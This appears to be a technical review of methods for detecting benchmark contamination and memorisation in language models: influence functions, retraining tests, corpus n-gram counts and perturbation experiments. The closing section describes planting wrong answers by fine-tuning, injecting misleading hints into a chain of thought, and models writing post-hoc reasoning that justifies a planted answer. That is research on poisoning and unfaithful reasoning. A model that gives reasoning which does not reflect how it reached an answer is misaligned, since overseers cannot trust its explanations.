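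For each leaked problem, the team checked whether the score of its copy in the training data was among the 100 highest or the 100 lowest. LoGra succeeded for 62% of the problems and STRIDE for 33%. In the models where the team ran both methods, at least one method succeeded for 74%. AirRep, which scores documents with a learned text encoder, ranked the copy in its top ten for 92%. But it did so just as often for problems the model had failed to memorise, so it was mostly matching identical text, which a string search can do with less computation.

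Counting the lowest scores as successes is generous. In one model that the team examined closely, LoGra put 15 of 45 copies near the top and 12 near the bottom, where a score means the document harmed the answer. A copy identical to the test question should have the same gradient as the question, so with damped curvature the formula can only score it as helpful. The 12 low scores are probably errors, unless the software computed the two gradients differently.

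This test also assumes that the tester already knows which problems leaked. *Attribution Method Comparison*, a short demonstration page for the same task, covers the case where the tester doesn't. Averaged over five models, the rank correlation between each method's scores and whether a problem had leaked was 0.117 for AirRep, 0.115 for STRIDE and about 0 for LoGra. Even a perfect detector would score below 1 on this measure, reaching about 0.48 with 45 leaked problems among 545, for example. The results are still poor, given that each leaked problem had 100 copies.

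LoGra's scores in the closely examined model suggest a reason. The highest score any training document received for a problem averaged about 390,000 for leaked problems and 1.9 million for clean ones, so flagging the problems with the highest scores would have tended to pick the clean ones. The factor $1-p$ would produce this pattern, because the model was confident about the leaked answers and their gradients were small. The log-odds loss might correct this, but Yu and colleagues tested that loss on individual facts, not on leaked benchmark problems.

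## Telling recall from general skill in influence results

Influence scores are poor at identifying leaked questions, but testers also use them to work out how a model reached a particular answer. The testers rank the training documents by influence and read the top ones. If a few documents have most of the influence and contain the answer, the model probably recalled it. If many documents have a moderate influence and use the same method without stating the answer, the model probably generalised.

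The shape of the ranking is weak evidence by itself. If a model repeats a solution it memorised from 200 identical web pages, each page has only 0.5% of their combined influence, so the ranking looks spread out. The ranking can also look spread out because the tester searched only a sample of the corpus, which didn't include the page the model memorised.

Influence concentrated in a few documents doesn't always mean recall. A model may have learned a rare technique from the only page that explains it well, and if it can apply the technique to new numbers, it has generalised. The attribution method may also have ranked the wrong document first. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did badly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't always bring a matching change in its behaviour.

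It is more useful to know what the top documents contain, and whether the same documents also influence the answers to similar questions.

### How influence spreads as models grow

This way of reading influence results for large language models goes back to Grosse and colleagues, who ranked training passages for four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In their units, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as probable. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight answers they plotted. In the 22-billion model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. The highest scores declined smoothly, with no passage far above the rest. Grosse and colleagues concluded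 that typical answers don't come from copying a handful of passages.

They also checked whether the method could recognise obvious recall. For six famous quotations that the model could complete, the top passages always contained the quotation, but their scores varied widely. The best passage scored 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and 0.009 for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. A passage that influenced the answer to a school maths problem scored 0.081, so by score alone, the model would seem to have relied more on a specific text for the maths problem than for the Tolstoy line.

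The Tolstoy score is probably low because the model already predicts the line well. If it gave the line a probability of 99%, no document could raise the log-probability by more than about 0.01.

The influential passages changed with model size. For the maths problem, which asks how many clips Natalia sold in two months, one of the top passages for the 810-million-parameter model was a legal text about a lift accident, apparently because it mentions clips. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem and the next was a calculation of an average number of friends. Grosse and colleagues also translated two English questions and their answers into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, English passages that influenced the original answers had almost no influence on the translated ones, but this influence grew with model size. For simple facts,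 though, the top passages often contained the fact whatever the size of the model.

The influence for quotations and simple facts was mostly in the upper layers of the largest model, while for maths and programming it was mostly in the middle layers. This difference might help to identify recall, but it is a tendency across a small set of questions.

Influence also depended on word order, which was less expected. Grosse and colleagues made up sentences that the model had never trained on and measured how much they would influence the statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded, but the influence dropped sharply when the name came first. Deleting the presidency from these reversed sentences made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the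 name alone. Order mattered in translation too. One passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin answer, but only 0.030 when the Mandarin came first.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents the words it has already read in its lower layers and predicts the next ones in its upper layers, so reading a name does little to help it predict that name. They add that full training might carry knowledge across word orders in ways the estimate misses. Either way, a leaked answer key that prints the answer before the question could get a low score, so finding no such pages at the top of a ranking is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

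### Comparing facts with procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared answers that need a stored fact with answers that need a method. For two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) by influence, sampled from the models' shared pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning tasks were finding the slope of a line through two points (both models), two-step arithmetic (the smaller model) and linear equations (the larger one). The models could do each type of reasoning task with at least 80% accuracy.

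To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p(\text{answer})$. This removes the problem with the Tolstoy line. If the line had a probability of 99%, its information content would be about 0.01, so its score would rise from 0.009 to about 0.9, which indicates a very strong influence.

By this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, which fits the usual inference. But in the larger model's correct answers, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning, which does not fit it. Influence fell with rank $r$ roughly as $r^{-0.36}$ for reasoning and $r^{-0.32}$ for facts, so the 100th document had about 19% of the top document's influence for reasoning and 23% for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which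 would spread influence over more documents. They also suspect noise, because the top document for the most concentrated slope question was about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

The content of the documents separated the two kinds of question much better. Ruis and colleagues searched for each answer in the 500 documents that most influenced it, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand.

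| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

Many answers to the arithmetic questions were in the sample, but answers to the slope and linear-equation questions may have been mostly missing. For arithmetic, a keyword search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 questions, in documents that had not reached the top 500. For the problem $(5+4)\times2$, a list of number puzzles containing "4+5=9" ranked 2,140th. For slopes and linear equations, the search found answers to only three steps. The 0% for the larger model therefore shows little about whether it would have used a stored answer, since the sample contained hardly any.

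Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in equations or in code, ranked highly for the slope questions. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

Ruis and colleagues then tested whether the same documents still helped when a question's numbers changed. For each pair of questions, they correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. As a control, they wrote questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. That question had an average correlation of 0.05 with the real slope questions.

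Some of the other controls correlated more strongly, so Ruis and colleagues counted how many pairs within each task had a higher correlation than any pairing of that task with a question that needed no reasoning. For slopes, 138 of 190 pairs did in the larger model and 120 in the smaller one. The count was 84 for arithmetic and only 34 for linear equations. They conclude that superficial similarities mostly explain the correlations for linear equations.

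Layout explains part of the remaining correlation. Two slope answers that were identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two others used the same steps and got the same result, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. The answers to two factual questions had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both were short and ended in a quoted word.

Another difficulty is that the scores cover the whole written solution. Most of a slope answer is standard wording, such as the sentence that introduces the formula, and only a few tokens give the results of the subtraction and division. Documents that explain slopes would make the standard wording more likely whether or not they helped with the calculation. Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers contributed little to the correlations, and suggest that the attention layers, which their scores leave out,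 may handle them. The results are good evidence that the models learned from many documents about the method how to set out a solution, but weaker evidence about how they did the sums.

The two models' scores for the same questions also had an average correlation of only 0.02, even though both models had trained on the same data. The larger model may have relied on different documents, as Grosse and colleagues' results would suggest, but noise in the scores would also produce a low correlation.

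### Questions from before and after the training cut-off

When the training corpus is secret, testers often compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cut-off, the date of its latest training text. A drop after the cut-off suggests that the earlier questions leaked into the training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show that the result of this comparison depends heavily on how the questions were written, and use influence functions to investigate why.

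The researchers collected 20,277 maths and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of them into 1,643 questions that each needed at least five steps to solve. Eight models with different training cut-offs answered the questions. If training on a paper helped a model answer questions about it, accuracy should have been lower for papers released after the model's cut-off. Instead, it was 2.2 percentage points higher on average across the eight models and two subjects, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 3.8. This range treats the 16 results as independent, but the models answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Accuracy rose after the cut-off for every model in physics and fell for two of the eight in maths.

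o4-mini created fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers by removing five important terms from each abstract. Across 400 papers, accuracy was lower on those from after the cut-off, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These drops are too small to show much, because the standard error of each difference would be more than 2 points even if the 2,000 blanks were independent and divided evenly around the cut-off. Three other models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on an older set of preprints.

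Rewording existing questions had a similar effect. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their cut-offs. This drop was no longer clear after o4-mini rewrote the problems so that the same solution still worked. The results were more mixed for multiple-choice questions about news events on Wikipedia:

| Change in accuracy after the cut-off (points) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |
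|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | −2.65 | −1.04 | −7.59 |
| Reworded questions | −0.62 | +2.81 | −4.99 |

About two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's drop remained. This is unsurprising for news, because a model lacks information about events after its cut-off, however the question is worded. A drop on such questions can therefore reflect missing knowledge of the world, even if no questions leaked.

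Zhang and colleagues think o4-mini's rewriting changes the material so much that models no longer recognise it. To test this, they took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2 7B, an open-data model. They wrote one question of each type per paper and ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on the answers.

| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Model-written questions |
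|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| In the top three | 100% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the high ranks as clear recall of the training data. The gap between the two types of question is far too large to be chance, but shared wording is a simpler explanation. Each fill-in-the-blank question is the source paper's abstract with five terms missing, so nearly all of its words also appear in the source. A plain word search would probably find the source too, and they don't compare their results with one.

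Shared wording can produce a high score even for text the model has never trained on, as Grosse and colleagues' sentences about Astrobia show. Repeating the ranking with 40 papers published after OLMo 2's cut-off would be a useful control. If these papers also ranked first for their own abstracts, the 77.5% would not be evidence of recall.

The small pool of documents also makes the source easier to find, and TRAK's results showed how much this matters. In the full corpus, the source would compete with other pages that quote the same abstract or discuss the same theorem, but few of those pages are likely to be among 10,000 random documents.

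The low ranks for model-written questions are also hard to interpret. OLMo 2 may have answered them with general mathematical knowledge, or it may have failed most of them, in which case there was no successful reasoning to trace. Much stronger models got between 14% and 50% of these questions right, and Zhang and colleagues don't report OLMo 2's accuracy. They also didn't retrain the model without the 40 papers, a test that would show directly whether either type of answer depended on them.

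The warning about cut-off comparisons doesn't depend on the influence results. A score that stays steady across the cut-off doesn't show that the sources were absent from training, and easier later questions could hide a drop. But a tester may only want to know how much exposure to the sources inflated the score. If a model trained on a paper but gained nothing from it on a new question, that exposure didn't inflate the score.

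### Checking influence by retraining

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did retrain their models. They studied grammar, where a model can learn a rule without seeing many examples of it. They trained five small models (67 million weights) on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical patterns from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. One pair contrasts "Phillip was lifting this mouse" with "Phillip was lifting this mice".

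A right-or-wrong mark has no useful gradient, so they used a smooth measure. For a grammatical sentence $x^+$ and an ungrammatical one $x^-$, it is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-).$$

The gradient weights each pair by $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 when the model has no preference ($m=0$) and about 0.05 when $m=3$. The ranking therefore favours training sentences that help with pairs that are hard for the model.

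For each pattern, Dai and colleagues used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contained it, which they call direct evidence. The 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, were the indirect evidence. They removed these, retrained the model from the same starting weights and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the ranking. For comparison, they also retrained and tested the model after removing 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and word frequencies and, separately, the 60,000 that shared the most words with the test pairs according to BM25.

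| Accuracy on unseen pairs (%) | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without BM25's choice | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this mouse", not "this mice" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| "ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

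Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The median extra drop was about 12 points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on each of the others by only 0.3.

The largest losses need careful interpretation, because guessing would get half the pairs right. A fall to 6.3% means that the retrained models nearly always scored the ungrammatical sentence higher. Losing a weakly learned rule would only bring accuracy down to about 50%, so the removal must also have pushed the models towards the ungrammatical version. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models had barely learned, they may have shifted preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates. The seven patterns that the original models got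 right more than 85% of the time are a fairer test. Their extra losses of 3.2 to 11.7 points are still clear evidence that the ranking found sentences that mattered.

Much of the indirect evidence had a structure similar to the pattern. One test pair, about a group of actresses who thought about Alice, tests whether a model prefers "healed themselves" to "healed herself". An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which, like the test pair, has a phrase between the plural subject and the pronoun. For the 11 patterns that allowed a comparison, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions in the rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. The indirect evidence shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than the random sentences did.

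Some of the evidence counted as indirect contained the pattern itself. The rule for phrases like "this mouse" recognised only 450 nouns, so sentences with "those products" were counted as indirect. Some of the loss for that pattern may therefore come from removing ordinary examples of it.

For the five patterns with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison is uneven because the direct sentences were chosen at random, while the indirect ones were the most influential available. In most cases, many direct examples also stayed in the corpus.

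The balance between direct and indirect evidence also depended on how far down the ranking Dai and colleagues looked. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", direct evidence made up 90% of the top 100 sentences but 15% of the top 60,000. Someone who read only the first 100 would conclude that the model relied on examples of the pattern, the opposite of what they would conclude from all 60,000. The same problem could affect Ruis and colleagues' search of the top 500 documents, so testers should report results at several cut-offs.

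Testers could adapt this design to a benchmark. They would remove every copy of the leaked questions, including semantic duplicates, from the training data for one run, and an equal amount of the most influential other text for a second run. If accuracy fell only in the first run, the model was probably relying on recall, whereas a drop only in the second would mean it had probably learned from related material. The obstacle is the compute needed for retraining. Dai and colleagues' influence calculations took 190 GPU-hours, while training all 275 of their small models took about 5,700.

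## Comparing answers and reasoning steps with word patterns in the training text

Counting words in the training corpus requires no gradients or retraining, so testers can do it for every answer a model gives. If the model gives high probability to continuations that are common in its training text and low probability to rare ones, frequency may be driving its answers. If its probabilities are unrelated to the counts, it may be applying a method or guessing.

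This is evidence of a looser kind of memorisation than recalling a leaked question. A model can follow common word patterns even on a question that isn't in its training corpus, and those patterns can lead to a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

### Counting phrases of any length

The simplest way to predict text from counts is an n-gram model. For a run of tokens $w$ and a possible next token $x$, it estimates

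$$P(x\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(wx)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

If "natural language" appears 1,000 times in a corpus and "processing" follows it 300 times, the estimated probability that "processing" comes next is 0.3. Short runs of preceding tokens leave out most of the context, but most long runs never appear in the corpus, which makes the denominator zero. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use the longest run of preceding tokens that appears at least once. For the text "I love natural language", that run would be "natural language" if "love natural language" never appears in the corpus.

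Storing the count of every phrase would be impractical. A table of five-token phrases alone would take up 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The infini-gram index uses a suffix array instead, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the list is:

| Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
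| 6 | a |
| 1 | aabaca |
| 2 | abaca |
| 4 | aca |
| 3 | baca |
| 5 | ca |

The letter "a" appears four times, and the four entries that begin with it are next to one another. To count any phrase, the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps per entry for a trillion tokens. The index needs 7 bytes per token and returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average.

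Counts predict ordinary writing quite well. Liu and colleagues tested them on documents held out from the Pile, the corpus that Pythia trained on, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test. The counts predicted the correct next token 47% of the time, and more than 75% of the time when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. They predicted the ends of common phrases well but facts poorly. The people who wrote the test documents were mostly not reciting the Pile, so a close match between a text and the counts is not enough to show that a person or model memorised it.

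Small changes in wording make exact matching fail here, as they do in searches for leaked questions. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), after the variables in a long passage of code were renamed, the only pieces that still matched were short and shared by many documents, so the search no longer ranked the true source first.

### Linking phrases in the question to phrases in the answer

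Next-token counts only cover adjacent words, but the evidence for an answer may be a document that mentions the subject of the question in one paragraph and the answer in another. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) count how often a phrase from a task's questions and a phrase from its answers appear in the same document. They count the pairs whose phrases an embedding model gives similar vectors, and call these pairs task-grams. For translation, one task-gram is "reaction of the market" and "La reacción del mercado".

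They then count the training documents that contain both phrases. For a question phrase $a$ and an answer phrase $b$, the estimate from the corpus is

$$P_{\text{corpus}}(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)},$$

where $C$ is a count. The model's own probability for $b$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens of $b$, given the question and the correct answer up to that point. Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between the two probabilities over all the pairs in the test set.

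Suppose the corpus estimates for five pairs are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the model's probabilities for the same pairs are 0.60, 0.70, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first two pairs have swapped places in the ranking, and so have the last two. With $d$ the difference between a pair's two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8.$$

Only the order matters. The model's probabilities are much higher than the corpus estimates, but this has no effect on the result.

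Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, testing them on translation between European languages (WMT), trivia questions (TriviaQA), exam questions (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8K). They found that the Pile, the models' training text, contained no long strings from these tests, so word-for-word leaks shouldn't explain the results.

| Task | Correlation with the corpus | As the model grows |
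|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Lower for three-word phrases | Falls |
| WMT | Not significant | More phrase pairs that the corpus lacks |
| GSM8K | Not significant | Rankings disagree more |

The figures for TriviaQA and the knowledge subjects are based on three-word phrases. On TriviaQA, five-word phrases and next-token counts both gave correlations below 0.25, so documents linking a short phrase in the question to the answer explained the model's probabilities better than long matching strings did.

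Bigger models did better on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from better memorisation on TriviaQA and from better generalisation on the other three.

The TriviaQA result is convincing, since a document that mentions both the subject and the answer will often state the fact. A separate gradient-based estimate also gave such documents more influence on TriviaQA than on MMLU or WMT. The conclusion about the other tasks is weaker because Wang and colleagues define distributional generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, and a low correlation can have other causes. A model that guesses at random will have a correlation near zero, and so will a model that has memorised everything, because it gives rare answers the same high probability as common ones. The falling correlation on MMLU's knowledge subjects could therefore mean that larger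 models had memorised more of the rare facts.

Guessing is a concern for GSM8K, where the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation, so they switched to the share of pairs that the two rankings ordered differently. That share rose with model size, but it is hard to see how it could be evidence of successful reasoning in models that almost always failed.

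Comparing the four tasks is also risky because their phrase pairs came from different sources: 20 million translated sentences for WMT, separate training questions for TriviaQA, and the test questions themselves for MMLU and GSM8K. The trends with model size within each task are safer to interpret.

One experiment varied phrase frequency by having GPT-4o rewrite the instruction before each question, using phrases that were either common or rare in the training corpus. On TriviaQA, Pythia 12B scored 28.7% with the common wording and 23.2% with the rare wording, and an instruction-tuned OLMo model scored 29% and 10%. On GSM8K, the same OLMo model scored slightly higher with the rare wording (7.9% versus 6.3%), but the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The TriviaQA gaps are too big to be sampling error, but each depends on a single pair of instructions, so another difference between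 the two wordings, such as how firmly they ask for a short answer, could have caused them.

### Scoring each token in a chain of thought

A correlation over a whole test set can't show where a particular answer went wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, apply the same idea to single tokens. Their method, STIM, takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at one point in its reasoning. It ranks them by the model's probability and again by how often each goes with the surrounding words in the corpus. The rank correlation between the two lists is the memorisation score. STIM calculates it for three kinds of context:

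| Score | Context | What STIM counts for each of the 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The longest run of words just before the chosen token that appears with it in the corpus | How often the token follows that run |
| Mid-range | The five most influential tokens in the model's answer so far | How often the token appears near them |
| Long-range | The five most influential tokens in the question | How often the token appears near them |

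STIM finds the influential tokens by altering parts of the text and measuring the effect on the model's output. For the mid-range score, it uses only the shortest opening part of the answer from which the model would produce the chosen token without the question. Li and colleagues call the source with the highest of the three scores the dominant source.

In Li and colleagues' main example, OLMo 2 13B had to count how many times "pitanga", a fruit, appears in a list of pitangas and yumberries. The model went through the list item by item and then wrote that pitanga was "appearing 5 times". Li and colleagues mark the "5" as wrong. The "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the corpus, so they conclude that the model followed a familiar phrase instead of counting.

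With 20 tokens and no ties, the correlation is $\rho=1-\sum d^2/1330$. A score of 0.81 is a strong relationship, since it means that a token's ranks typically differ by 3.6 places, compared with about 8 for unrelated rankings. The other two scores are consistent with no relationship, because the correlation between two random rankings of 20 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.23.

But the model may still have counted. It went on to list five positions where it had found a pitanga (1, 2, 5, 7 and 10), so its total matches its list. It may have misread the items before it reached the phrase "appearing 5". We can't tell from the printed example, because the list in the paper has only nine items, six of them pitangas, and the model refers to a tenth.

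In another example, the model had to convert the binary number 10010110 to base 10 and wrote 180 instead of 150. The local score was −0.19 and the mid-range score 0.09, so Li and colleagues attribute the error to the long-range context. The number 180 often appears in the corpus near symbols from the question.

### Ordinary and unusual versions of the same tasks

Li and colleagues compared ordinary tasks with versions that are rare in training text. They changed the GSM8K problems by making the numbers larger, dividing them by 100 or writing them in binary. The formula task used only the calculations from those problems, changing "220 + 23 − 80" to "2437 + 270 − 897", for example. The rare versions of the counting task used rarer fruits or longer lists, and the rare version of the capitalisation task asked for a capital on the last word only instead of title case.

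| Task | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, unusual (%) | Wrong tokens with local score highest, ordinary (%) | Wrong tokens with local score highest, unusual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.0 | 25.6 | 67.3 | 47.4 |
| Formulas | 89.8 | 39.3 | 51.7 | 44.3 |
| Counting | 43.1 | 19.2 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Capitalisation | 26.7 | 53.1 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

For the last two columns, a second model looked for the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in that step. In every setting, the words immediately before a wrong token were its dominant source more often than either of the other contexts, and they were the dominant source for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

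The local score is highest for 67% of wrong tokens, but this doesn't mean that local word patterns caused 67% of the errors. STIM labels the highest-scoring source as dominant even when all three scores are low. If the counts were unrelated to the model's probabilities, the highest of three independent scores would still average about 0.19. The breakdown also covers only wrong tokens. If the local score is highest for two-thirds of correct tokens as well, the 67% describes how the model writes in general and doesn't help explain its mistakes.

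High scores were somewhat better at locating errors. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was one of the wrong tokens 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token picked at random. For GSM8K and its variants, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%.

Picking at random is easy to beat, though. In a step such as "Rick killed 11 * 1111 = 12221 wolves today", the error is far more likely to be in a number than in "Rick" or "wolves". Always picking the number after the equals sign, or the token the model predicted with the least confidence, might well do better than 45.5%. Without such comparisons, it is unclear how much the corpus counts contribute.

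### Why a high score may not mean memorisation

Frequent continuations are often correct. The most common number after "2 + 2 =" in any large corpus is surely 4, and a model that can add will also rank 4 first, so its probabilities will agree with the corpus counts even if it never uses them. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since correct steps scored higher than faulty ones on the ordinary tasks. On the unusual tasks, the faulty steps scored higher. In a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, correct steps averaged 0.392 and faulty steps 0.356 on ordinary tasks, while correct steps averaged 0.443 and faulty steps 0.468 on unusual ones.

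Li and colleagues interpret the reversal as the model falling back on familiar patterns that don't suit the problem. This is plausible and consistent with the scores. But a model that has failed to work out the next number still has to write something, and a common number is a natural guess. In that case, the frequent token would be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

The same difficulty arises with exact matches to the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the whole training corpus of an OLMo model for strings in its answer, in about 4.5 seconds on average. When OLMo solved a problem from AIME, a maths competition for American school pupils, the tool found one of its calculations word for word in the training data. This was the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. Anyone who knows the formula would write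 much the same line. The developers warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer.

Rare inputs, like many disguised questions, are also harder to solve. Multiplying four-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two-digit ones, so even a model with a perfectly general method would have more chances to make an error. Binary problems prevent the model from using decimal arithmetic, which it was trained on most. Dividing a problem's numbers by 100 can make it absurd, for example by having someone buy 0.1 of a CD instead of 10 CDs. The fall from 82.0% to 25.6% combines all these effects with any loss of recall, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the GSM8K score comes from memorisation.

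Capitalisation is an exception, which shows that the effect depends on the task. When the model reasoned in writing, it did twice as well on the unusual version as on the ordinary one. When it answered directly, its accuracy fell from 87.5% on the ordinary version to 47.8% on the unusual one. Li and colleagues suggest that the model can recall familiar titles directly and that writing out the steps interferes with this. If so, recall helps with the ordinary version, and the chain of thought causes the errors.

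They also argue that written reasoning makes a model depend more on familiar patterns, because the accuracy gap between ordinary and unusual inputs is wider with it. For formulas, accuracy fell by about 50 points with written reasoning and 22 without. But the model kept 44% of its accuracy with written reasoning and only 34% without, which suggests the opposite.

A better comparison would hold difficulty constant. Testers could use two sets of sums with the same number of digits and carries, one with numbers that are common in the corpus and one with numbers that are rare. If accuracy still differed, frequency would be a much stronger explanation.

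### Counting in the wrong corpus

STIM's scores depend on counts from the text the model trained on, but Li and colleagues appear to have used a different corpus. They say OLMo 2 was pretrained on Dolma 1.7. According to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* by Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens came from another collection of web pages, DCLM-Baseline. Only a few specialised parts, such as academic papers, maths and Wikipedia, came from Dolma, and they total about 107 billion tokens, less than 3% of the mixture. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the same mixture.

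The infini-gram service's *API Endpoint* page lists separate indexes for Dolma 1.7, with 2.6 trillion tokens, and for the full training data of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in the study, with 4.6 trillion. If the paper describes its index correctly, nearly all of its counts come from text outside OLMo 2's main web collection.

The mismatch probably makes little difference for common phrases. "Appearing in" should be more common than "appearing 5" in any two huge collections of English web pages. The mismatch matters more for long or rare strings, which may appear in one collection and not the other, and the local score always uses the longest string that can be found.

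The gaps in Dolma's counts matter most for maths. After pretraining, OLMo 2 was trained for a shorter stage on a mixture that included 10.7 billion tokens of maths, most of it synthetic. The mixture contained GSM8K's training problems. Dolma's counts would miss most of this material, although it is the text most like the model's GSM8K solutions. This extra training also suggests another reason for the 82.0%. OLMo 2 had already trained on GSM8K-style problems with ordinary numbers, so some of its advantage on the ordinary version may be shallow generalisation.

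The mid-range and long-range scores are also less reliable because they depend on how often two tokens appear near each other, which infini-gram only estimates for common tokens. By default, it looks for pairs up to 100 tokens apart. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, it checks a random 50,000 documents, and infini-gram comes with a warning that this can return a count of zero even for words like "birds" and "oil". Digits and arithmetic signs are far more common than either word, so with the default settings many of the counts for maths problems would be noisy. This would lower the mid-range and long-range scores and make local patterns look dominant. The local score is mostly unaffected because infini-gram counts continuous strings exactly.

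Repeating the analysis with the index of OLMo 2's full training data and with exact counts for pairs would fix all of these corpus problems. Until someone does that, the 67% is best treated as provisional.

### Disturbing the reasoning and the memory separately

Frequency counts can only show that an answer agrees with the training text. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead interfered with the model and observed how its answer changed. They tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA and ARC, using only questions each model had answered correctly.

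To disturb the reasoning, they let the model write its chain of thought, then added a misleading line to the end, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", before the model gave its final answer. To disturb the memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate the question with the wrong option that the original model thought most likely, then let it reason as usual. They also did both at once, with the added line and the planted memory favouring either the same wrong answer or different ones.

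Adding a line and planting an answer each changed some of the models' answers in every setting. Together they changed more answers when both pointed to the same answer. When they pointed to different answers, some responses followed the added line and others followed the planted answer. In these conflicts, R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's larger R1, followed the added line 37.8% of the time and the planted answer 38.1% of the time.

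Planting a wrong answer in the training text is a good way to detect recall. If a model gives that answer just after training on it, but didn't before, recall is by far the most likely explanation.

The planted answers also affected the models' reasoning. In some cases, a model's chain of thought argued for the planted answer before the model gave it. Wang, Li and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation. It was more common in models that had learned to reason from another model's outputs than in those trained by reinforcement learning. A tester therefore can't assume that a plausible written solution produced the answer.

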